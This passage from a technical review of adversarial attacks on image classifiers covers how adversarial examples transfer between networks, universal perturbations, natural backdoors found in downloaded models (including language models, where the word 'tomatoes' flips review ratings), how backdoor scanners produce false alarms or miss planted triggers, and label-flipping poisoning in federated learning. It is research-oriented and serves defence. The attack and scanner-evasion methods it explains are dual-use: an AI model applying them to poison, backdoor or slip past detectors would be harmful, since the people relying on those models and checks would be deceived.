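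Transferred errors also tended to stay within broad groups of classes. Of the examples that started from canine images, 84.6 percent landed in another canine class. The share would be 12.9 percent if errors were spread evenly over the other classes, because 130 of ImageNet's 1000 classes are canine. In smaller groups, a smaller share of errors stayed within the group, but that share exceeded the even-spread figure by a much larger factor.

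| Group | Classes | Errors that stayed in the group | Expected under an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Primates | 20 | 56.8% | 1.9% |
| Snakes | 17 | 53.1% | 1.6% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Crustaceans | 9 | 46.9% | 0.8% |

Canine images also yielded more transferred examples, about 21 per image compared with about 14 for other images. This is probably because each breed closely resembles many other classes, so a modest perturbation is enough to change the predicted class on almost any network.

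### Do such errors count as attacks?

In a standard untargeted test, an attack succeeds if it changes the model's prediction from one brown dog breed to another. Ozbulak and colleagues question whether this should count as much as a misread road sign that causes an accident. They regard many of the transferred errors as plausible misclassifications. A few may not be errors, because some of ImageNet's labels overlap.

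Another reason for doubt is that networks can make errors without an attack. In the companion study, Ozbulak and colleagues added random noise or changed the contrast, within the same cap of 38, and at least one network changed its answer on 9,615 of the 19,025 images, or about half. The transfer success rate also depended on the choice of images, and could differ by up to 12.5 percent between random samples of 1,000.

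A single untargeted success rate doesn't show how many of the errors serve a particular attacker's aim. All 53,294 transferred examples from canine images count if the attacker needs only a wrong label, but just 8,205 of them were classified as something other than a canine. Of the transferred examples from images of all living things, only about 10 percent were classified outside ImageNet's "organism" branch.

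### Same mistake or a different one?

Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, compared the surrogate's wrong answers with the attacked model's. They started with images that both models classified correctly and kept the altered versions that fooled the surrogate. They then counted how often the attacked model gave the right answer, the surrogate's wrong answer ("same mistake") or another wrong answer ("different mistake"). The main experiments used the ten-class datasets CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

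In most of the attacked model's errors, it chose the same wrong class as the other model. Pairs of models between which examples transferred more often also agreed on the wrong class more often, with a correlation above 0.99 in every main experiment. Transfer and agreement were both more common when the two models had similar decision boundaries.

One experiment used targeted PGD on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the attacked model. A repeat of the experiment used both ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 as surrogates.

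| Outcome | ResNet-18 alone | With DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 not fooled | 414 | 1,988 |
| ResNet-18 fooled, VGG-16 not fooled | 3,910 | 1,954 |
| Different mistake | 250 | 216 |
| Same mistake | 426 | 842 |

Two models can give the same wrong class for most adversarial examples that transfer, even when most examples don't transfer. With one surrogate, 63 percent of VGG-16's errors matched the surrogate's wrong class, and with two surrogates 80 percent matched. If VGG-16's errors had been unrelated to the surrogate's, about 11 percent would have matched. But matching errors made up only 8.5 percent of all 5,000 attempts with one surrogate and 16.8 percent with two.

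For untargeted attacks, high agreement between models is weaker evidence. Suppose two unrelated models each send 60 percent of their fooled cats to "dog" and 5 percent to each of the other eight wrong classes. They will agree on 38 percent of the cats that fool both (0.6² + 8 × 0.05²), because both tend to confuse cats with dogs. To tell whether anything specific to the image carries over, a researcher has to compare the agreement with this baseline, which requires the adversarial confusion matrices of both models. Choosing targets at random largely avoids the problem, because the surrogate's output class is then mostly unrelated to what the image looks like.

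Even very similar models can misclassify the same adversarial example in different ways. Waseda and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same design and initial weights, which differed only through random effects in training such as the order of the images. On STL-10, a one-step targeted attack still caused the two networks to predict different wrong classes in around 20 percent of cases. Allowing larger changes to the images increased the number of shared mistakes but did not reduce the number of different ones.

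Agreement was also much rarer with more classes. Waseda and colleagues repeated the test on pictures of 100 aircraft variants, such as the Boeing 737-700. When targeted attacks built on ResNet-18 fooled VGG-16, the two networks predicted the same wrong class in only 6.0 to 9.8 percent of cases, depending on the attack. That is still well above the 1 percent expected by chance. Untargeted attacks led to the same mistake much more often. When the two wrong classes differed, they tended to be aircraft from the same manufacturer under untargeted attacks, but were more often from different manufacturers under targeted ones.

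### Shared features as an explanation

Waseda and colleagues use non-robust features to explain why two networks can make the same mistake or different ones. These features are patterns that help a network classify ordinary photographs but mean nothing to people. If both networks rely on the same pattern for "dog", an altered cat photograph that contains it can mislead both. If the image also contains a pattern for "frog", one network may respond more to the dog pattern and the other to the frog pattern.

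They tested this in three steps:

1. They altered training images so that one network would output one randomly chosen class and a second network would output another. On CIFAR-10, this worked for over 90 percent of the images.
2. They trained new networks on the altered images, using either the first network's wrong answers as labels or the second's. To a person, nearly all of these labels look wrong.
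3. They tested the new networks on ordinary images with correct labels. Accuracy well above 10 percent would mean that the altered images contained real cues for the classes in their labels.

For ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, networks trained on the first set of labels reached 51.3 and 53.9 percent accuracy. With the second set, a new VGG-16 reached 71.0 percent, but a new ResNet-18 reached only 10.2 percent, which is no better than guessing. Most of the other combinations were clearly above chance. So an image can contain cues for two wrong classes at once, and networks can differ in how well they learn from them.

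However, the researchers built these images to mislead two networks in different ways, so the experiment doesn't show that different mistakes arise like this when an attacker aims at a single class. Waseda and colleagues also don't rule out other mechanisms. The explanation does fit the results with two surrogates. An attack that has to fool both is more likely to use cues that many networks share, and less likely to use cues that work only on ResNet-18. That would explain why it fooled ResNet-18 less often and VGG-16 more often.

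### Models with no classes in common

In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing whether predictions on clean images can identify easy targets. They made 30 broad classes, each combining five ImageNet classes, and split them into two lists of 15. They trained the surrogates on one list and the attacked models on the other. In the first of two splits, the surrogates learned classes such as lizards and house cats, while the attacked models learned snakes and big cats.

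The researchers then ran ordinary images of the surrogates' classes through an attacked model and tabulated its predictions. The resulting table resembles a confusion matrix, except that the rows and columns list different classes. The model tended to classify lizards as snakes, for example, so an attacker who wanted it to predict "snake" could target "lizard" on the surrogate. The links between classes were much the same for attacked models with different designs.

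For the first split, they tested the eleven strongest links with a cap of 16 per colour value. Seven of the results, averaged over six attacked models, were as follows:

| Wanted class | Stand-in on the surrogate | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two dog classes | Spaniel | 69.2% |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 65.3% |
| Snake | Lizard | 56.5% |
| Big cat | House cat | 54.1% |
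| Beetle | Insect | 32.0% |
| Beetle | Spider | 5.7% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 2.1% |

Four of the eleven pairs stayed below 25 percent, so a strong link in the clean predictions isn't enough for an attack to succeed. Inkawhich and colleagues suspect that a strong link is necessary, but they didn't test weak ones, so it is hard to know how much using the table of predictions improves on choosing a stand-in at random. The figures above come from an attack on the surrogate's intermediate features. An attack on its final output never averaged more than 13.8 percent on the same pairs.

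The source class also made a large difference. With "lizard" as the stand-in for "snake", the attack succeeded on 84 percent of monkey images but only 32 percent of clothing images. With "insect" as the stand-in for "beetle", it succeeded on 51 percent of terrier images and 16 percent of fungus images. No source class was the easiest for both targets. The table of predictions doesn't explain this because it links the stand-in only to the target class, not to the source class. Visual similarity doesn't seem to explain it either, since monkeys don't look much like snakes, but Inkawhich and colleagues don't compare these rates with the attacked models' own confusion matrices.

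A larger test used ImageNet surrogates to attack models that recognise 365 kinds of places. Eight of the twenty target classes had a direct counterpart in ImageNet. Their success rates ranged from 20.9 percent for "barn" to 80.8 percent for "shoe shop" and averaged about 44 percent. The other twelve had only a related class as a stand-in and averaged about 26 percent. "Campsite" reached 59.5 percent with "mountain tent" as its stand-in, while "hot spring" reached only 6.6 percent with "geyser". A closer match between the labels seems to help, but success rates differed almost fourfold even among the classes with direct counterparts.

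### The same target on different networks

The earlier comparison of "bicycle" and "road" as targets on CIFAR-100 covered only convolutional networks. The attack behind it, from *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, used CLIP as its surrogate and added one fixed pattern to every image, with a cap of 32 per colour value. It reached "road" on far more images when the attacked networks were transformers (ViT and Swin):

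| Attacked networks | Reached "bicycle" | Reached "road" |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 95.3% | 14.6% |
| ViT | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| Swin | 96.2% | 87.1% |

So "road" isn't an inherently hard target. The explanation based on broad features such as colour may apply to the convolutional networks, but it doesn't cover the transformers. The attacked transformers may have behaved differently because CLIP's image network, in the version used here, was also a transformer, or because they started from published pre-trained weights. They were also much more accurate on ordinary images, at over 90 percent compared with 70 to 77 percent for the convolutional networks. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

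On ImageNet, the attack made ResNets classify 77.2 percent of images as "hen" when that was the target, but only 38.8 percent as "Labrador retriever" when that was the target. "Labrador retriever" was still among the top five predictions for 78.2 percent of images, so many were probably pushed towards dogs in general and classified as another breed. If so, a target class that models often confuse with others can be harder to hit exactly, because some images end up in similar classes instead. Frequent confusion between two classes may then help an attacker who starts with an image from one of them, but hinder an attacker who starts with an image from any other class.

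### What does a shared backbone add?

When the surrogate and the attacked model use the same public backbone, the attacker has less to guess. Suppose the owner of the attacked model leaves the backbone unchanged and trains only a new last layer. The attacker can then compute the exact features of any altered image. If an attack changes the features by Δh, the margin of source class s over target class t changes by

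(w_s − w_t)·Δh

The attacker knows Δh but not the weights w_s and w_t. The weights make no difference if an altered cat image has exactly the same features as a photograph of a truck, because any last layer will then give both images the same label.

Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, showed that an attacker may not need pictures of the new classes. In face and speech recognition, knowing the public model was enough to find inputs that triggered the new model's classes with high confidence. They asked whether an attacker can trigger each class at all, not how often inputs from one particular class can be misclassified as another.

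The advantage should shrink when the owner fine-tunes the whole network, since the features then change too. The studies of shared backbones described earlier don't show how much of it remains when the attacker targets a chosen class. Arakelyan and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success, and the newer work on inherited errors measures whether related models fail on the same inputs, not whether they give the same wrong answer.

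The strong correlation that Waseda and colleagues found suggests that related models, which share more errors in general, should also agree more often on the wrong class. But their networks didn't start from a public backbone, and even those with identical initial weights often disagreed on the wrong class. A direct test would fine-tune several models for the same list of classes, some from one backbone and some from different ones. Researchers could then attack one model and, for each pair of source and target classes, count how often each of the others outputs the target class. They would also need each model's confusion matrix on clean images, since related models may agree on a wrong class only because they already confuse the same classes without an attack.

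## Can one fixed pattern move a whole class into another in an unpoisoned model?

Most of the attacks described so far compute a new change for every image. A fixed pattern is more convenient because an attacker can compute it once and add it to any picture. But it has to work on images the attacker has never seen, so it can only exploit weaknesses that many images share.

### One change for almost every image

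Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint change that alters a network's answer on most images. Their program starts with an empty change v and goes through a set of training images:

1. Add v to the next image. If the network's answer changes, move on to the next one.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that pushes the image over a class boundary, and add it to v.
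3. If v now exceeds the cap, pull it back to the cap.
4. Repeat until the fooling rate, which is the share of images whose label changes, is high enough.

A universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every image, was computed from 10,000 training images and limited to changing each colour value by at most 10. It altered the predicted labels of 78 to 94 percent of ImageNet's validation images, depending on which of six networks was attacked. On one of the networks, a universal perturbation changed 85 percent of the labels, while random noise of the same overall magnitude changed 10 percent.

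Suppose 100 images each lie 0.5 from a flat boundary. If they all have to move in the same direction to cross it, one change of length 0.5 is enough for the whole set. If the 100 directions are all perpendicular, a common change needs a component of 0.5 in each, for a total length of 0.5 × √100, or 5. Small universal perturbations are therefore possible only if the directions largely agree. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that most of these directions lie close to a small set of shared ones. A random mixture of the 100 most important shared directions changed 38 percent of labels, almost four times as many as ordinary noise of the same length.

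### Dominant labels

The program accepts any change of label, but the new labels were not spread evenly. For GoogLeNet, one of the six networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph with an arrow from class i to class j whenever most images of class i were relabeled as class j. The graph consisted of separate clusters, and most arrows in each cluster led to a single label. They called these labels dominant and suggested that the corresponding classes occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

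Later researchers looked for the cause in the perturbation itself. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) compared the logits for a perturbed image with those for the clean image and those for the perturbation alone. The perturbed image's logits correlated strongly with the perturbation's and only weakly with the clean image's. They conclude that the perturbation contains the dominant features and that the image acts like noise. *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* (2021) reports a similar pattern for logits averaged over many perturbed images. In *FG-UAP* (2022), every network tested most often gave perturbed images the same label it gave the perturbation alone.

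Suppose a cat photograph has logits of 6 for cat, 5 for dog and 0 for truck, and a pattern on its own gets 12 for truck and 0 for the others. If the logits added up, truck would win by 12 to 6, and it would also win on any other image whose margin against truck was below 12. Real networks don't add logits this neatly, but the example shows how a pattern can produce the same label whatever the source class is. The grey textures that made a ResNet-50 label many different pictures "elephant" may have worked in a similar way.

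The source class still has some influence. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) found that fooling rates vary widely between ImageNet classes.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues didn't compare the dominant labels with the network's errors on clean images, so their results don't show whether clean images are also often misclassified as those labels. If the dominant labels occupy large regions, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest, many ordinary errors should probably fall in those regions too. The later explanation gives less reason to expect this, because the label would depend on which pattern the search happens to find. In their experiments, shuffling the training images and running the search again produced clearly different perturbations for the same network.

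A researcher could make the comparison fairly easily by computing many universal perturbations for one network, counting how often each label dominates, and checking those counts against the column totals of the clean confusion matrix. Most cells of an ImageNet confusion matrix are empty, but the columns for the better of PyTorch's two ResNet-50 models average nearly ten errors each, which is enough to identify strongly absorbing classes.

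An attacker can also choose the target label in advance. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) studies perturbations meant to move inputs from any class into one chosen class, and *Label Universal Targeted Attack* (2019) describes an attack in which the attacker chooses the source class as well.

### Natural backdoors in downloaded models

Universal perturbations are faint and cover the whole image. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for a wider range of patterns. They took 20 kinds of backdoor that other researchers had planted by tampering with training, and looked for patterns of the same kinds in models that nobody had tampered with. The simplest is a patch:

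x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

Here x is the image, p is the pattern, and the mask m gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1. The original pixel stays where m is 0, and the pattern replaces it where m is 1. The search adjusts m and p so that the model outputs the target class on a few hundred sample images, with a penalty if the patch gets too large.

One study examined 56 downloaded models: 20 ImageNet classifiers from PyTorch, 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, 14 language models and 2 models that analyse computer code. It found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. One was a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, less than 1 percent of the picture, that made a VGG-16 give the target label to 93.82 percent of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. In a model that rates film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the rating of 90 percent of the test reviews.

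In the most striking result for a single pair of classes, a DenseNet-161 labelled every cat image "bird" after the attack. The attack used one fixed function to compute a different pattern and position for each image, so the result doesn't show that one fixed pattern would have the same effect on every cat image.

For the CIFAR-10 models, Tao and colleagues tried five or six randomly chosen target classes and reported the best success rate for each model. Patches averaged 88.3 percent, and the lowest rate for any model was 75.9 percent. Patterns that slightly warp the image averaged 31.5 percent. Replacing half of each image with half of another had the highest average, 99.95 percent, but a person might also be unsure how to label such an image. The total of 315 therefore depends partly on which changes count as backdoors.

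The study doesn't show whether confused pairs are easier to attack in this way, because Tao and colleagues chose their class pairs at random and didn't set out to compare confused pairs with others. In one further experiment, they built patterns that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks at once and tested them on five others. The only class pair they used was dog to cat, going by the dataset's usual numbering. Most of the patterns still succeeded on more than 70 percent of images. The main exception was a style change meant to turn images of every class into cats, which worked on only about half the images for three of the networks. Tao and colleagues suspect that all the networks had learned the same misleading low-level features from the training data. Dogs and cats may be a favourable case because networks often confuse them, but the experiment has no other pair for comparison.

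### Measuring the distance between two classes

The class distance from s to t is the size of the smallest common change that moves most images of class s into class t. As a formula:

D(s→t) = smallest size of δ such that f(δ(x)) = t for at least a share q of the images x in class s

In this formula, δ is the change, f is the model, and q is a share chosen beforehand, such as 90 percent. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) describes two ways to estimate such a change. The first starts with no change and follows the gradient until enough images of class s are classified as t, then measures the length of the resulting change. The second searches for a patch and measures its area. The first used 10 correctly classified images per class, and the second used 20.

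Both methods give an upper limit on the distance from one class to another, because a better search might find a smaller change. The result also depends on q and on the kind of change, so two classes can be close for patches and far apart for faint overlays. The distance from cats to dogs can also differ from the distance from dogs to cats.

Two classes can have a high confusion rate and still have a large class distance. In the earlier example with two bell curves, the model confused cats with dogs far more often than with trucks. But to reach 90 percent of the cats, an attacker who tailors the change to each image needs a cap of about 4.6 for "dog" and only 1.4 for "truck". One change shared by all the images can't do better than tailored ones, so the class distance from cat to dog is at least 4.6. The distance from cat to truck could be as low as 1.4 if the cats all need to move in similar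 directions. Cat and dog can be far apart despite the frequent confusion because the errors on clean images come from the most doglike cats, while class distance depends on nearly all of them.

### Why close classes mislead scanners

A company that buys a trained model usually has no access to the training data, so to check for a backdoor it has to examine the model itself. For each class, Neural Cleanse, a well-known scanner, searches for the smallest patch that moves images of all other classes into that class. A planted trigger is often small, so an unusually small patch for one class suggests a backdoor.

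To decide what counts as unusual, scanners often compare each size with the median. Here are the patch sizes for two invented models with ten classes each:

| Model | Smallest patch found for each class | Score of the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 40, 42, 45, 47, 48, 50, 52, 55, 58 | 3.7 |
| B | 20, 22, 26, 33, 47, 48, 50, 52, 55, 58 | 2.1 |

The median is 47.5 for both models. The median of the ten gaps from it is 5 for model A and 9 for model B, and multiplying this by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. The smallest patch is 27.5 below the median, so its score is 27.5 / (1.4826 × 5), or 3.7, for model A and 2.1 for model B. The largest of ten scores drawn from a standard bell curve exceeds 2.57 about 5 percent of the time. A scanner with that threshold would flag A and pass B.

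The scanner can be wrong about both models. If nobody has poisoned model A and the class with the patch of size 20 is just naturally easy to reach, the scanner has raised a false alarm. If the patch of size 20 in model B is a planted trigger, the scanner has missed it because three naturally easy classes make small patches look normal.

A single close pair of classes is unlikely to cause a false alarm in Neural Cleanse, which looks for one patch that moves images from every other class into the target class. But some attackers plant a backdoor for only one source class, so other scanners, such as PT-RED, search each pair separately. In those searches, one naturally close pair can cause a false alarm. When Xiang and colleagues searched every pair of CIFAR-10 classes and looked only for unusually small changes, they flagged all ten of their clean models.

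Such an alarm is false only in that nobody has poisoned the model. Tao and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit a natural backdoor just as well as a planted one.

### Class Subspace Orthogonalization

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, try to make scanners ignore a class's ordinary features. A scanner that searches for inputs the model strongly labels "dog" may find fur and snouts, which legitimately support the label. A planted trigger also produces that label but has little to do with dogs.

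They explain the idea with a linear classifier in which one number measures a class's ordinary features and another measures the trigger. "Dog" has weights (5, 0), and "truck", which has a planted backdoor, has weights (3, 2). Among all inputs of length 1, the highest logit equals the length of the weight vector, which is 5 for "dog" and about 3.6 for "truck", so the clean class looks more suspicious. If the scanner may use only inputs perpendicular to a class's ordinary features, the highest logit drops to 0 for "dog" and 2 for "truck", so the backdoored class stands out.

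In a deep network, ordinary features and triggers don't separate this cleanly, so Class Subspace Orthogonalization (CSO) uses a penalty:

1. Collect a few clean images of each class. Ten per class were enough in the main experiments.
2. Run them through the network up to its last convolutional layer and record the features.
3. For each class, learn a mask with one number between 0 and 1 per feature. The network should still recognise the class from the features the mask keeps, and fail to recognise it from the rest.
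4. Run the scanner as usual, but add a penalty when a candidate input's features resemble the masked features of the class under test. The resemblance is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of features, averaged over the clean images, with negative values counted as zero.
5. Compare the classes as before and flag any outlier.

CSO doesn't change the model, and it discourages the scanner from using a class's own features rather than forbidding it.

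Yang and colleagues added CSO to several scanners, including MMBD, which looks for inputs where one class beats all others by an unusually large margin. They ran each scanner five times on each of ten clean models per dataset. The datasets include GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, and 40 classes from TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet. The table shows how often the scanners wrongly reported a backdoor.

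| Scanner | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 28% | 38% | 90% |
| Neural Cleanse with CSO | 30% | 26% | 72% |
| PT-RED | 38% | 58% | 0% |
| PT-RED with CSO | 28% | 34% | 0% |
| MMBD | 14% | 24% | 22% |
| MMBD with CSO | 4% | 14% | 12% |

CSO reduced false alarms in seven of the nine comparisons, though with only ten models per dataset the smaller differences mean little. MMBD raised fewer false alarms on every dataset. Neural Cleanse still raised one in most runs on TinyImageNet, so CSO can't reliably prevent false alarms in every scanner.

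CSO brought larger gains on poisoned models. For backdoors from one CIFAR-10 class to another, adding CSO to MMBD increased the share of runs in which it detected the backdoor and identified the right target. That share rose from 66 to 96 percent when the trigger was a small patch, from 32 to 78 percent for a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image, and only from 0 to 20 percent for a trigger that warps the image. Yang and colleagues had deliberately poisoned as few training images as possible, which makes detection harder.

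Similar classes could be a problem for CSO because they share features. On CIFAR-10, the average resemblance to the target's own features was 0.24 to 0.39 for source images, compared with 0.50 to 0.77 for images of the target class. Yang and colleagues attribute the overlap to traits that many of the animals share, such as eyes and legs. The averages don't show how well CSO works for a pair as similar as cats and dogs.

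One experiment used a trigger made from the target class's own features. Pieces of a dog's face were blended into other images, with "dog" as the target. MMBD with CSO detected this backdoor in every run when the blend was at most half dog, and in 90 percent of runs at the strongest blend, which was four-fifths dog. So a trigger that looks like its target class doesn't necessarily escape detection, at least for this target.

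### Does the pattern work for other pairs?

Xiang and colleagues' scanner, UMD, uses a different clue. They designed it for attacks in which one trigger affects several pairs of classes, for example by turning cats into ships and horses into frogs. A pattern recovered from the first pair should also work for the second if a planted trigger causes both errors, but there is no particular reason to expect this if the classes in each pair are just naturally close.

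UMD works in four steps:

1. For every ordered pair of classes, find the smallest common change, as in estimating class distance.
2. Apply the change found for one pair to the source images of every other pair, and count how many land in that pair's target class. Xiang and colleagues call this share transferability. With ten classes there are 90 pairs, and so 90 × 89, or 8,010, values to compute.
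3. Starting from the two pairs whose changes work best for each other, build up a group of pairs with high transferability inside the group and low transferability to pairs outside it. Each source class may appear only once.
4. Check whether the changes for this group are unusually small compared with those for all other pairs. If they are, report a backdoor.

The last step scores the group with a formula like the one for the invented models, except that it uses the reciprocal of each size, 1/D:

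r = (median of 1/D in the group − median of 1/D outside it) / (1.4826 × typical gap outside it)

Using the group's median keeps one naturally close pair from deciding the result. The threshold rises with the number of pairs, because extreme values are more likely to occur by chance when there are more pairs. It is about 3.2 for ten classes and about 4.0 for the 43 traffic-sign classes.

The transfer test sharply reduced false positives. Xiang and colleagues' full method, UMD, flagged one of the ten clean CIFAR-10 models, compared with all ten when they used size alone. When they added transferability as a score without forming groups, they still flagged six. UMD also detected an average of 91 percent of the poisoned CIFAR-10 models, compared with 74 percent for the best of five earlier scanners. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it detected 85 percent of the poisoned models but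 also flagged 20 percent of the clean ones.

Classes that are easy to reach from everywhere could still cause false alarms. A pattern that the network associates with birds may make it classify both cats and dogs as birds. The change computed for cat to bird would then also work for dog to bird, and vice versa, even in an unpoisoned model. UMD allows these two pairs in one group because their sources differ and pairs may share a target. Xiang and colleagues warn that changes computed from many images tend to pick up real class features and transfer between clean pairs, especially pairs with the same target, so they recommend using few images.

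UMD has less evidence when an attacker plants a backdoor for a single pair of classes, because there is no second planted pair to confirm the first. Xiang and colleagues report that UMD can still detect such backdoors because the trigger usually affects other source classes too. An attacker can reduce this side effect by also adding the trigger to training images of other classes and leaving their labels correct. When Yang and colleagues did this, the share of other-class images that a one-pixel trigger sent to the target class fell from 36 to 4 percent.

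## Does choosing a confusable pair help someone who poisons training data?

Poisoning changes the model, but a confusion matrix made beforehand could still help an attacker choose which classes to target. If a network can barely tell dogs from cats, a few misleading examples might be enough to erase the distinction, while teaching it that frogs are trucks should take more work. By this reasoning, similar classes should be the easiest to swap.

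What the network has to learn depends on the kind of poisoning, so the reasoning may hold for one kind and fail for another.

| Kind of poisoning | What the attacker changes in the training set | What the finished model should get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | The labels of source-class images | Any source-class image |
| Correctly labelled poisons | The pixels of some images, very slightly | Usually one image chosen beforehand |
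| Triggered backdoor | Some images, often with their labels | Source-class images that carry the trigger |

### Flipped labels

Suppose an image could plausibly belong to only two classes, and r is the probability that it belongs to the source class. If the attacker relabels a share m of all source images as the target class, images like this one carry the source label with probability r(1 − m). A model that learns these frequencies switches to the target class when the probability falls below one half, which happens when

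r < 1 / (2(1 − m))

If 10 percent of the labels are flipped, the limit is about 0.56, and at 30 percent it is about 0.71. Flipping labels therefore moves the boundary between the classes, and images with r between 0.5 and the new limit change sides. A pair that the model often confuses should have more such images. An unmistakable source image, with r = 1, wouldn't switch until half the labels were flipped.

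Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, compared pairs of classes that an unpoisoned model confuses more or less often. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to a few participants, they train it on their own images, and the server averages the results. The experiments had 50 participants and ran for 200 rounds, with five participants in each round. Malicious participants relabelled all their source-class images as the target class and otherwise followed the rules. Because the data were spread randomly over the participants, the share of malicious participants is roughly the share of source-class labels that were flipped.

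For each of two datasets, the researchers chose one pair that an unpoisoned model confused often, one that it confused rarely and one in between. They measured the damage as the drop in recall, the share of source-class images that the model labels correctly. The losses below are in percentage points, and the last column comes from a separate comparison.

| Source and target | Clean errors per 1,000 images | Loss with 30% malicious | Loss with 50% malicious | Extra loss if the final round was poisoned |
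|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog to cat | 200 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 15.6 |
| Car to truck | 56 | 36.3 | 54.7 | 12.1 |
| Plane to bird | 16 | 48.3 | 70.5 | 8.6 |
| Shirt to T-shirt | 118 | 19.9 | 43.4 | 23.4 |
| Coat to shirt | 51 | 28.7 | 58.9 | 38.1 |
| Trouser to dress | 18 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 11.9 |

On CIFAR-10 (the first three rows), the least confused pair, plane to bird, had the largest loss in four of the six settings that Tolpegin and colleagues count, and dog to cat had the largest loss in the other two. Their table, however, lists seven shares of malicious participants, from 2 to 50 percent. On Fashion-MNIST, they rate coat to shirt as the most successful attack, although shirt to T-shirt had more than twice as many clean errors. With 30 percent malicious participants, the Fashion-MNIST pairs with fewer clean errors had larger losses. The researchers conclude that clean errors don't necessarily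 correlate with an attack's success, and that an attacker may find it hard to identify the most vulnerable pair.

The data support only this cautious conclusion. Three pairs can be ordered in six ways, so any particular order has a one in six chance of occurring by accident.

Two of the four results that favour plane to bird also do so only because the unpoisoned model had higher recall for planes than for dogs. It labelled 69.2 percent of dogs correctly, and this had already dropped to zero with 40 percent malicious participants, so the loss for dogs could not exceed 69.2 points. Planes started at about 82 percent and lost 73 points with 40 percent malicious participants and 70.5 points with 50 percent.

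Dividing each loss by the starting recall makes the comparison fairer. With 30 percent malicious participants, the dog class lost about 72 percent of its correct predictions, the plane class 59 percent and the car class 41 percent. Dog to cat is then the easiest pair on CIFAR-10, as expected, although plane to bird is still easier than car to truck. On Fashion-MNIST the order is still the reverse of what was expected. The trouser class lost about 42 percent, the coat class about a third and the shirt class 27 percent.

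The results are also noisy at low levels of poisoning. With 10 percent malicious participants, the losses were 10.2 points for plane to bird, 7.9 for dog to cat and 6.0 for car to truck. In another table, which seems to use the same share, all three are between 6.1 and 6.3. A likely reason is that the results depend heavily on who takes part in the last few rounds. If 5 of 50 participants are malicious and the server picks five at random, the final round includes at least one malicious participant about 42 percent of the time. On CIFAR-10, recall was 12 points lower on average when it did. Each figure is an average of ten runs, and chance differences in how many of those runs had a malicious participant in the final round could shift it by about two points.

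The last column of the table shows the gap between runs with a malicious participant in the final round and runs without one. On CIFAR-10, this gap does follow the order of the pairs' clean errors, and on Fashion-MNIST it is smallest for the least confused pair. Tolpegin and colleagues don't discuss this pattern. It comes from the same six pairs, so it is no stronger than the evidence for their negative result, but it makes that result less clear-cut.

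Lost recall also leaves out the errors the model made before the attack. If all the new errors land in the target class, the poisoned model labels about 28 percent of dogs "cat" and about 12 percent of planes "bird" when 10 percent of participants are malicious. An attacker who only needs dogs to pass as cats is better off with the confusable pair, but the model already labeled 20 percent of dogs "cat" before the attack.

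The boundary rule also wrongly predicts that with 30 percent of the labels flipped, only planes that already look fairly birdlike should switch. Nearly half of all planes did. This may be partly because the rule assumes a fixed training set, while a federated model changes with each round's participants. Recall could fall by 40 to 60 points when a round included three or four more malicious participants than the one before. Federated systems therefore remain a concern, and Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) still treat flipping from one chosen class to another as a threat that needs its own defence in *GShield*.

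### Flipping to the nearest class

Other researchers have based attacks on this intuition. In *Semi-Targeted Model Poisoning Attack on Federated Learning via Backward Error Analysis* (2022), the attacker has a fixed source class but can choose the target class, and does so using the distances between classes in the network's features. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* that the network should learn to mislabel one class as another more easily if the two are close together in its features.

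They describe two ways to find the nearest class. If the attacker's own data resemble everyone else's, the attacker averages the features of each class and picks the class whose average is closest to the source class's average. If not, the attacker tries each wrong label on some source images and picks the one that gives the smallest gradient, meaning the smallest change to the model.

The gradient method is closely related to the confusion matrix. For one image with the label t, the gradient of the usual training loss with respect to the logits has a squared length of

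1 − 2p_t + Σₖ p_k²

where p_k is the probability that the model gives class k. The sum is the same for every label, so the wrong class with the highest probability has the smallest gradient. For the cat photograph from the first section, the gradient has a length of 1.02 for the label "dog" and 1.22 for "truck". Repeated over many cats, the method should usually pick the largest wrong entry in the cat row of the soft confusion matrix. The two can still disagree, because the attack looks at the gradient for the model's weights rather than for its logits alone.

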